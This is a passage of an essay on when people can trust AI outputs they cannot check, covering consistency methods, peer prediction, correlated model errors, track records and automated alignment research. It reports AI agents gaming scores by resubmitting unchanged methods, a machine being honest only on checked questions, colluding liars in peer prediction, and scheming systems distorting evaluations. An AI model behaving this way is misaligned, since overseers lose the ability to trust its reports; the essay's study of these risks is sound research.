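Removing a contradiction between forecasts does not necessarily make them accurate. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least 1 percent of the vote and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least 5 percent. Changing both figures to 45 percent makes them consistent, but the true chance might be 10 percent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a method that instead reconciles forecasts by revisiting the reasoning behind each one, and reports that this improved accuracy as well as consistency.

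Like repeated sampling, these checks mainly reduce false acceptance, but they also give some protection against false rejection. If a machine gives baffling answers but passes thousands of checks it could not have prepared for, it is very unlikely to be answering at random, so people have a reason not to dismiss it as broken.

### Training a model on labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and used agreement to decide which answers to treat as true. They designed their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), for tasks that people can't grade reliably. It takes a set of claims and looks for the true-or-false labels with the highest score, which is

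α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

Mutual predictability is high when the model can confidently guess each label from all the others, and α sets how much this counts. One example has four claims: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests that check it, and the reverse of each. Four ways of labelling these claims true or false avoid contradiction, including one that favours both lying and cheating. The model can more easily predict the labels that favour honesty and correct code from one another, because they fit the idea of harmlessness it has already learned.

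The search usually starts with about eight random labels. It then picks a claim, gives it the label that the model thinks most likely given the others, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that a poor start doesn't trap it. Wen and colleagues then trained models on the finished labels and compared them with models trained on labels that people had supplied:

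| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with supplied labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise correct solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Recognise true answers where misconceptions are common | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choose the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Tell whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The blog task is closest to Bailey's problem because people are bad at it. Five annotators were right only about 60 percent of the time, so if they had graded the model, they would have marked many of its correct answers wrong. ICM avoided this kind of false rejection. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers could confirm that ICM had worked.

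Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM could not do. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem did not include this rule. The method can only elicit concepts that are already prominent in the model.

In practice, the concept that stands out most may not be truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods of this kind, including a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. When they asked which political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. In other tests, nearly all the training examples had the same correct label, or the questions were about political values and had no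 agreed answer. No method did reliably well on any of these challenges. The failure is the same kind as with the poems, though the models were small by current standards and larger ones might do better.

ICM can also find labels for questions of opinion. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used it to predict how people in different countries would answer survey questions. The predictions were 71.7 percent accurate, compared with 71.2 percent when the model saw examples of real answers. However, the method brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia and made the predictions for Brazil worse. The opinions ICM reconstructed for one country will often contradict those it reconstructed for another, so a set of labels can fit one point of view very well and still be false.

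Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the search for agreement produces correct answers by bringing out information already in the model from its original training. Their guarantee of accuracy is strongest when the model's initial expectations closely match the process that generates the right answers. For strong knowledge, people could not find out whether the model met that condition. If it didn't, ICM could increase false acceptance by making the model more consistently wrong.

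### Scoring answers by how well they predict others

Peer prediction is a way of rewarding honest answers when nobody has an answer key. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it from work on human crowds. Two systems, the source and the target, answer the same question separately. A third, the expert, estimates how probable the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source's score is

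ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

Suppose the question has two possible answers that are equally likely to be right, and the source and the target each find the right one 80 percent of the time, independently. If both are honest, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time. An expert who knows these figures starts at 50 percent for the target's answer. It moves to 68 percent if the source gives the same answer and to 32 percent if the source gives the other one. The source therefore earns ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 for a match and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 for a mismatch. If the target is honest, the source's average score depends on its behaviour:

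| Source's behaviour | Chance of a match | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives its honest answer | 68% | 0.07 |
| Gives no answer | none | 0 |
| Answers at random | 50% | −0.07 |
| Gives the opposite of its honest answer | 32% | −0.21 |

Honesty earns the highest score here, even though no one, including the expert, needs to know the right answer. But if the target also gives the opposite of its honest answer, the two lying systems match 68 percent of the time and score as well as two honest ones. Qiu and colleagues prove that each participant does best by answering honestly when the others are honest, but they acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion.

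Researchers tested peer prediction on about 37,000 questions from 85 fields. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. It recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model. Training on these scores worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. In a separate test, direct judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. A weak expert can be enough because it only has to judge how one answer bears on another, which is easier than knowing which is right.

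Peer prediction thus reduces the chance of accepting a lone liar's false answers. But if one machine is right where all the others make the same mistake, its answer may not help a weak expert predict theirs, and it will then get a low score. Qiu and colleagues point out that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. The expert, though, would have to infer the others' likely mistakes from the correct answer, which is hard if it can't follow that answer.

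### When machines share their mistakes

None of these methods can rule out a set of claims that is false but perfectly consistent. If a mapmaker makes every distance 10 percent too long, the distances still agree with one another, but anyone who measures a single road will find the error. Similarly, a machine with a mistaken theory could give the same answer every time, pass every logical check and label every claim to fit the theory.

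Consulting other models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. In one set of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, with more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company tended to share more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which makes it harder to check the most capable models against one another.

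Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, including many that the vote got wrong.

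How much agreement adds to the evidence depends heavily on whether the models make their mistakes independently. Suppose a model endorses 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, so its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4. If five such models make independent mistakes and all endorse a claim, the combined ratio is 4⁵, or 1,024, which raises a claim's chance of being true from 1 percent to 91 percent. If the five always give the same verdict, they count as one model, and the chance rises only to about 4 percent.

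When models agree on an answer that is marked wrong, they are sometimes right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On one of these, every model chose the same one of the nine wrong options, and on six others, 36 of the 37 did. The models may have shared a misconception, but the answer key could also be mistaken. People can look up the answer to an exam question, but for a claim that nobody can check, they would have to decide whether the models agreed because they had all found the right answer or because they had all learned the same mistake. People can measure how often models share mistakes on questions with known answers, but models might share many more on questions that no human can answer.

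## How far does a good record carry over to claims that cannot be checked?

When agreement among machines can't settle a claim, people can look at how often a machine has been right before. This record comes from its answers to checkable questions, meaning those whose answers people can confirm independently, without too much effort or expense, and soon enough to use them.

Suppose 95 percent of a machine's outputs are sound and the rest are faulty. Suppose also that 1 percent of the sound outputs and 90 percent of the faulty ones look like nonsense to people. Out of 10,000 outputs, 545 would then look like nonsense, of which 95 would be sound and 450 faulty. The chance that an output that looks like nonsense is sound is therefore 95/545, or about 17 percent, so people would be right to lose most of their confidence in it.

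Bailey thought that strong knowledge would look like nonsense too. If 90 percent of sound outputs look like nonsense, the same share as for faulty ones, then the 10,000 outputs include 8,550 sound ones and 450 faulty ones that look like nonsense. The chance that an output that looks like nonsense is sound is now 8,550/9,000, or 95 percent, the same as before anyone looked at it, because the likelihood ratio is 1.

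If insight and nonsense look the same, the appearance of a baffling machine's output supports neither of the only two responses Bailey saw, trusting the machine or declaring it mad. Reading the output should leave people as confident as they were before, whether that was 95 percent or 5 percent. Their judgment therefore depends on the probability they started with, called the prior, and on whether they had good reason for it. In the example, the prior came from the machine's record, which covers only questions that people could check.

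### A novice and two experts

People who consult specialists face a milder version of this problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He suggested looking at how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, any reasons they have to be biased, and how often each has been right. To show that bias matters, he cited a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies.

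Goldman thinks that past records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice who can't judge an expert's present claims presumably couldn't judge the earlier ones either, but Goldman replies that a claim can become easier to judge with time. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can infer that the person has some special way of knowing, without learning what it is. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine from tens of thousands.

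Here too, people can validate claims without understanding them. But every success in such a record is a claim that people could eventually check, so the record provides no direct evidence about claims that remain uncheckable.

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) objects that novices can't apply Goldman's criteria in the cases where they most need help. If a mechanic replaces your brake pads and the new ones work well, you have evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. In harder cases, experts disagree about what counts as success. COVID-19 lockdowns probably prevented many deaths from the virus but probably also caused economic and psychological harm, and a novice would need expertise to judge whether the people who recommended them were right. Levy also points out that a well-prepared debater can seem to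 have the better arguments without being right, and an articulate machine would have the same advantage.

Levy accepts that people use these criteria, but thinks they use them to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. This seems true of machines too. People who have seen a machine solve physics problems correctly may reasonably trust its answer to a similar problem, even if they haven't checked it. Levy's objection has more force when the new problem is so different that they can't tell whether the old successes are relevant.

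Records can also mislead people who read them perfectly. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists who repeatedly tossed a biased coin to estimate how often it landed heads. Each could see how accurate the others' predictions had been. In one version, the scientists learned only from their own tosses. In the other, they also adopted some of the opinions of those with the best records. Adopting these opinions made their beliefs less accurate overall and the community worse at recognising its most accurate members, because the scientists settled too early on the views of a few people.

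An example with two forecasters shows how this can happen. Huang scores each forecast as 1 − (forecast − result)², where the result is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. A forecaster who correctly says 60 percent will average 0.76 in the long run, and one who says 80 percent will average 0.72. But on each toss that lands heads, the wrong forecaster scores 0.96 and the right one only 0.84. About 22 percent of the time, the first three tosses all land heads, which puts the wrong forecaster ahead. If the others then start copying her, the mistake can spread before there are enough tosses to reveal it. Something similar could happen if developers trained new models on the outputs of whichever model had the best early results.

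### Reliable processes with hidden workings

Reliabilism is the view that people can have good grounds for a belief without knowing how the process that produced it works, provided that the process is reliable. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies this view to algorithms under the name "computational reliabilism". He holds that someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time.

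Durán uses more than past results to show that an algorithm is reliable. He compares the algorithm to a microscope, which scientists trust partly because its makers used the laws of optics and partly because trained observers can discuss what they see through it. For an algorithm, he looks for evidence of good technical performance, links to established scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by other people, including attempts to replicate its results.

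Durán uses an example to show why high accuracy isn't enough to justify believing a claim. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and reported an accuracy of about 95 percent. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that it had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that the network's result still doesn't justify believing that a person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to what people know about these.

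The network's accuracy would also have been misleading outside the study, because criminals made up about 40 percent of the study's photographs. Suppose the network is right about 95 percent of criminals and 95 percent of everyone else, and someone uses it in a town where 1 percent of people are criminals. Out of 10,000 people, it would flag 95 criminals and 495 innocent people, so only 16 percent of those flagged would be criminals. An accurate record on one group of cases can therefore give the wrong impression about another.

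It is unclear whether computational reliabilism would support belief in strong knowledge. Nobody could connect a claim beyond human understanding to established science, and Durán's main complaint about the face classifier is that it lacks such a connection. But he also says that no single kind of evidence is decisive for every algorithm. A machine with an excellent record under independent testing might therefore qualify even if nobody could relate its claims to existing theories.

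The philosopher Paul Humphreys has argued that a single terrible error can undermine an algorithm's reliability even if it hardly changes the success rate. For example, a program that has always identified the right suspect might one day accuse an innocent person. The harm from such a mistake matters when people decide whether to act, but Humphreys thinks it also matters to whether the program gives them knowledge. Durán (2025) replies in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that these errors occur when some evidence of reliability was missing, incorrect or inadequate. He proposes conditions that would lead people to suspend or revise their trust.

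One of Durán's examples is the European rocket Ariane 5, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after its first launch. Its engineers had reused navigation software that worked on Ariane 4. The software stored the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format that could not hold a number above 32,767, and the new rocket exceeded that limit. The software's good record on Ariane 4 was no evidence that it would work at speeds Ariane 4 had never reached. Durán notes that a formal analysis of the code would have revealed the problem. But this analysis requires knowing what the code is supposed to do, and people might not know this about a superior mind's reasoning.

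The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes a process's local reliability, in situations like the one at hand, from its global reliability, across all or many of its uses. The Ariane software was reliable locally but not globally. Durán suspects the same of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. He describes it as a success in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched what the local doctors judged best. The doctors may sometimes have been wrong, but Watson's American record was not enough to establish whether they were.

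### Why uncheckable questions may be different

In the example at the start of this section, the machine was right 95 percent of the time. That average could hide large differences between questions:

| Difficulty | Questions | Sound answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Medium | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Hard | 100 | 77 | 77% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

If the questions people can't check are at least as hard as the hardest ones they can, 77 percent is a better prior than 95 percent for the chance that an answer is sound, though it may still be too high. With that prior, a baffling answer has a 77 percent chance of being sound if insight and nonsense look alike. The chance drops below 4 percent if only 1 percent of sound answers look like nonsense, as in the original example.

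Training can also make a machine's accuracy differ between questions people can check and questions they can't. Developers can reward correct answers only when they know which answers are correct. On other questions, they may end up rewarding answers that impress graders, so a machine could learn to be accurate on the checkable questions but merely convincing on the rest. A machine that could tell which answers people would check might also be honest only about those. People can make such selective honesty harder by including questions whose answers they secretly know, as long as the machine can't tell these questions from the others.

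Some answers can't be checked for reasons unrelated to how hard the question is. Nobody alive today is likely to see the eclipse of 2130, but astronomers predict it by the same methods as eclipses a few years away, so their record carries over very well. The record is a much worse guide when people can't check an answer because the question is too hard for them, since it may be too hard for the machine as well.

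### Experiments with withheld answers

Researchers can measure how well a machine's abilities carry over by pretending not to know some of the answers. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a model at about the level of GPT-2 in place of human supervisors and trained GPT-4 on its answers, mistakes included. GPT-4 became more accurate than the weaker model, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. On language tasks, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 when the training also encouraged it to favour its own confident answers. It did less well at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer. Burns and colleagues warned that GPT-4 may already have learned much of what it needed from human writing, which would not contain superhuman knowledge.

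In a related 2024 study, Peter Hase and colleagues trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. These models often did nearly as well as models trained on hard questions. This was encouraging because people could provide reliable answers to the easy questions and hope the training would carry over to questions they couldn't answer.

Later results were less encouraging. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Myeongho Jeon and colleagues found that the strong model often ended up less accurate than its weak teacher when the teacher had to label unfamiliar kinds of data. They also developed a method that reduced the problem. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) ranked questions by how thousands of models had performed on them, and found that training on easy questions often helped little with much harder ones. In 2026, Canavan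 and colleagues also tested methods that learn from easy questions, and none coped reliably with the three challenges described in the previous section.

These experiments show that abilities sometimes carry over to harder questions, but not reliably. In every experiment the researchers knew the answers they withheld, so they measured how well a record carries over from some checkable questions to others. People still have to guess whether the pattern continues to questions they can't check.

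### Strange intelligence

People often treat success in one field as evidence of good judgement in another. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) half-jokingly suggests finding the economists who believed people had reached the Americas before the Clovis culture, back when this was a fringe idea, and following their investment advice. The idea is that if there is a general ability to tell good arguments from bad ones, these economists have shown they have it.

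Inferring from a good record that uncheckable claims are also right is riskier with machines than with people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI systems are likely to combine abilities and weaknesses in ways unfamiliar to people. A system may be far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, and may show superhuman insight and make bizarre mistakes within the same field. Image classifiers, for example, can recognise objects in a wide range of conditions but misidentify a picture after a change that no human would notice.

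Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that they lack general intelligence. They conclude that one bizarre failure doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence, and that one excellent result, such as a high score on an IQ test, doesn't show that it has broad abilities. If a human mathematician made an elementary arithmetical error in a paper, readers might reasonably doubt the difficult parts too. The same error in a machine's paper would be weaker evidence against the rest. By the same reasoning, a brilliant theorem from a machine is weaker evidence that its next claim is sound than the same theorem from a human would be.

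Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't measure how weakly a machine's abilities are related, but people could do so by comparing its results on many kinds of checkable questions. If its success in chemistry predicted its success in medicine quite well, a good record in one field would be some evidence that it is reliable in the other, but much weaker evidence that it is reliable in ethics.

### Rediscovering relativity

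Bailey imagined a superintelligence in 1600 discovering relativity on its own. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) propose an actual experiment based on a similar idea. Developers would train a machine only on information from before a great discovery, such as special relativity in 1905, and see whether it could make the discovery itself.

A committee would choose the discovery and keep later knowledge out of the training data. Historians would help write the questions, which should describe the puzzles that motivated the original discoverers without hinting at the solution. The machine could ask for the results of experiments that were possible at the time. It would pass if it produced ideas that were formally equivalent to the original discovery or included it. Benrimoh and colleagues limit the test to physics and mathematics because deciding whether two ideas are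 equivalent would be harder in other fields.

One test of a machine is whether it can discover relativity from the evidence available in 1905. Some people think passing would strongly suggest that a machine could become superintelligent. Failing would be less informative, since a machine that fails might still make new discoveries from today's evidence.

A pass would be impressive, but it would give limited evidence about discoveries that nobody has made, which Benrimoh and colleagues themselves call "by definition, unknown". The examiners would recognise relativity because they already understand it, so by Bailey's definition the machine would have found only weak knowledge. The test also uses problems that humans have solved, while open problems may require evidence that nobody has collected, or ways of thinking that neither people nor the machine can manage.

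Counting rediscoveries also isn't enough to show how far people should trust the machine's other claims. Suppose two machines each rediscover five out of ten historical theories. The first gives up on the remaining five problems, while the second confidently proposes a wrong theory for each. All of the first machine's confident claims were right, but only half of the second's were. The proposed rules allow a machine to give up, so examiners could record this difference.

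Benrimoh and colleagues suggest that machines that pass their rediscovery test should go on to unsolved problems, starting with mathematics and physics, where people can verify the solutions. In mathematics, AI systems reached that stage in 2026 without taking the test. People accepted the Navier–Stokes theorem because Lean had checked a proof, and they didn't need to know whether the model could have discovered relativity. A record of rediscoveries would be more useful for claims that have no such check, but those are also the claims for which it is hardest to know whether the record applies.

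### When the answer key is wrong

People can also underestimate a machine when the answers they check it against are wrong. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. An error in a problem does not always make its official answer wrong, but when it does, a machine that finds the right answer gets no credit.

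OpenAI found a similar fault in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks in which a model must fix real software and automated tests check the fix. In February 2026, the company reported on an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of these, about 82 tasks or 16 percent of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI sells models that this benchmark measures, so Goldman would advise some caution about its finding, but Epoch AI also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which could make their records look too good.

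Suppose the machine in the original example is sound on 95 percent of questions, but the answer key rejects 10 percent of its sound answers. Its recorded success rate will be 85.5 percent. Suppose also that 1 percent of sound outputs and 90 percent of faulty ones look like nonsense. People who use the recorded rate as their prior will estimate that an output that looks like nonsense has about a 6 percent chance of being sound, when the correct figure is 17 percent.

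The better the machine is, the larger the share of its apparent failures that are errors in the answer key. In this example it seems to fail 14.5 percent of the time, but about two thirds of those answers are correct. If the machine were right only 60 percent of the time, just 13 percent of its apparent failures under the same key would be correct answers. People who test a very capable machine should therefore examine the questions it seems to get wrong before they lower their opinion of it.

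The auditors could find the faulty tests because they understood what the software was supposed to do. If a machine corrected a mistake that every human expert shared, and nobody could follow its reasons, the examiners would probably mark its answer wrong and have no reason to recheck the answer key.

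## When should people act on an output they cannot check?

People can use a machine's record and whatever checks they manage to make to estimate how likely its output is to be sound, but whether they should act on it also depends on what they stand to gain or lose. Someone who thinks a berry is probably harmless may sensibly refuse to eat it, and a doctor may give a dying patient a drug that will probably fail.

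Suppose people gain G if they act on an output that turns out to be insight, lose L if they act on nonsense, and neither gain nor lose if they decline. If the output has a probability p of being insight, acting brings them pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero only when

p > L/(G + L).

If G is 10 and L is 1,000, the threshold is 1,000/1,010, or about 99 percent. If people can run a trial and undo it, so that L is only 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent.

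In the previous section's example, a baffling output from a machine that is usually right had a 17 percent chance of being insight. At those odds, people would lose about 828 on average by taking the dangerous action and gain about 0.9 by running the reversible trial. They should refuse the first and try the second, although their belief about the output is the same in both cases. Even if the chance of insight were 95 percent, they would still lose about 40 on average by taking the dangerous action. Bailey's two responses, trusting the machine or declaring it mad, do not distinguish between these decisions.

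### What the threshold leaves out

The formula assumes that people lose nothing by declining. If they lose D by declining, the threshold falls to (L − D)/(G + L). A patient who will die without a cure may lose nothing more by taking a useless drug. In that case L equals D, so the threshold is zero and the drug is worth taking if it has any chance of working.

People can also wait. Suppose G and L are both 10 and the output has a 60 percent chance of being insight. Acting now brings 6 − 4 = 2 on average, so under the formula they should act. But if a test next year will settle the matter, and the delay reduces the gain by a fifth, they can wait and act only if the output is insight. That brings 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 on average. In this example, waiting is better as long as more than a third of the original gain remains after the delay.

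A small trial can be worth running even when people should refuse the full action. Suppose the output behind the dangerous action has a 17 percent chance of being insight, and a trial that always reveals the truth reduces the payoff by 0.5. Running the trial and acting only if it succeeds brings 0.17 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.2 on average. Real trials sometimes give wrong results, though. To raise the chance of insight from 17 percent to above 99 percent, people need a result nearly 500 times as likely for insight as for nonsense.

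One trial will seldom provide such strong evidence, but people can ask the machine for parts of its claim that they can check. For example, it might make three independent predictions, each certain to come true if the claim is sound and 10 percent likely if it is not. If all three came true, the chance that the claim is sound would rise to 99.5 percent. The predictions have to depend on the claim, because true statements about chemistry would not support an unrelated recommendation.

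### Refusing whatever nobody can check

Some people would reject every output they can't check. The best argument for this rule is that nobody knows what probability to put into the formula when a source may be broken or trying to deceive them. The rule also gives developers a reason to build systems whose claims people can check.

Park (2026) argues in *Automation Without Understanding* that a government might use an AI system for military logistics or financial risk because it is usually right, and come to depend on it so heavily that officials can no longer question its advice. Park would require AI systems to put the claims that a serious decision depends on into a form a machine can check. Independent auditors could then test those claims without relying on the system's own justification. Park concedes that a valid proof may still rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question.

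Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people could never check the outputs they would need most. His 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin*, is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with broad abilities like those of humans. Yudkowsky expects that once one group can build an AGI capable of killing everyone, others will soon be able to as well. He concludes that the leading group must use its system to stop the others, which he calls a "pivotal" act.

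1. If people could carry out a pivotal act today, they would not need an AGI for it.
2. A system that can plan one must therefore know things about the world that people don't.
3. People can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do.
4. So they can't make sure that the plan is safe before they carry it out, and if it kills everyone, nobody can try again.

Yudkowsky compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study it and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they don't know.

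The argument is weakest in the move from step 3 to step 4. People can sometimes check an answer without tracing how it works, as they did with the Navier–Stokes theorem. If a plan came with a formal proof that it was safe, they could check the proof. But nobody has a formal definition of "causes no serious harm", and the proof would need an accurate description of the world. This reply therefore helps with mathematics and some software, but not much with plans that would change the world.

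The thirteenth-century readers could also build one air conditioner and feel the cold air, but they might miss a slower effect. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons in cooling systems for decades before chemists realised in the 1970s that these gases could damage the ozone layer. The engineers who designed those systems understood why the air came out cold, so even understanding how a design works doesn't guarantee foreseeing its consequences.

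Another reply is that people may not need a single decisive act. They could use many modest outputs, each of which they can check, to improve computer security and find better ways of testing AI. Yudkowsky thinks this would not stop a reckless developer from building something lethal, and that even if the leading groups all held back, they would only delay it. That is a judgement about politics and technology, so someone who thinks governments could enforce limits on AI can agree that people can't check a pivotal plan but deny that they need one.

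### Trusting the source instead

People could also defer to a system if they had strong evidence that it was reliable and honest. This is the only policy that would let them use strong knowledge that makes no testable difference.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A reader can assess a string theory textbook by trying to follow its claims, or by checking its authors' reputations and other physicists' reviews. Most judgements mix the two. For example, a detective might believe a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect doesn't seem able to invent such a story. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if the suspect were a superintelligence.

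To judge the process, Carlsmith suggests experiments like Hase's, in which researchers train a system on easy problems and test it on harder ones. They could also examine its inner workings for signs of deception. He warns that a "scheming" system, meaning one that hides its aims to gain power, could distort this evidence. He doesn't think people have to stop supervising such systems in order to use them.

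Deferring to a machine is hard to justify when the required accuracy is high. A machine that is right exactly 99 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of answering 300 test questions in a row correctly. So people would need about 300 straight successes to be 95 percent confident that a machine is right more than 99 percent of the time. Even then, the record might not carry over to the questions they can't check.

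### Keeping mistakes reversible

A more cautious policy is to act on unchecked outputs only where people can undo the damage. They can then try many baffling ideas, keep the ones that work and drop the rest. In 100 of the reversible trials described earlier, each with a 17 percent chance of success, they would expect to gain 170 from the successes and lose 83 on the failures.

Science often corrects itself in a similar way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Most believed in it until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Physicists could be wrong for decades and still recover, because their mistake did not stop anyone from running better experiments.

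The policy depends on knowing which mistakes are reversible. If one in every hundred failed trials caused permanent damage worth 1,000, people would lose about 740 on average over the 100 trials instead of gaining 87. They would gain on average only if fewer than about one failure in 950 caused such damage, and establishing that would take a very long record.

People also can't undo a mistake they don't notice, or one they have come to depend on. A hospital could try an AI system for reading scans and plan to return to human radiologists if the system did badly. But if the hospital dismissed its radiologists in the meantime, it would no longer have that choice.

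### Slowing down until checking improves

People could delay more capable AI systems until they have better ways to check them. Waiting might make it easy to test a claim that would be reckless to act on today.

Carlsmith considers such restraint extremely important, even if AI systems can do much of the safety research, but he worries that a long global pause would be hard to achieve. Yudkowsky objects that computing power and knowledge of algorithms keep spreading, so a pause by the leading developers only postpones the danger unless progress stops everywhere. A delay would still be useful if people spent it learning to check what the systems produce. But patients may die waiting for drugs that a more capable system would have found.

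A delay brings little benefit if the people who could improve checking are leaving the field. Park argues that this is happening in American mathematics. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half.

Park also shows why automatic checking still needs mathematicians who can notice what a formal proof leaves out. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The same day, nine mathematicians published a paper verifying and explaining the argument. One research team had an automated system translate the disproof into Lean, but Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory, so the system filled gaps with placeholders that compiled but proved nothing. Another team completed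 a translation, but only by assuming the two deepest results without proof.

### When AI systems do alignment research

Developers already face these choices in alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Human researchers are few and slow compared with AI systems, so developers want the systems to do more of this work. The safety of a future system might then depend on research that people can't fully check.

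Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how people can judge them. For some tasks, researchers can measure progress with a number. In what he calls normal science, they can test an idea with experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue about it. He includes philosophy in this last category, along with some alignment research, such as overall strategies for making a superintelligence safe. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it does not belong there because physicists could test its predictions.

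AI systems have done well on tasks that give them a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to two days.

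The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. Raising a model from 60 to 80 percent, for example, would score 50 percent because it closes half the gap to 100. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which for three scores is the cube root of their product. Scores of 50, 50 and 0 percent therefore give an overall score of 0, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring one of the tests.

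For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These extra tests matter because the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault. If all 150 were equally good and luck typically moved a score by 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score.

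Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the humans had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so the comparison favoured the agents.

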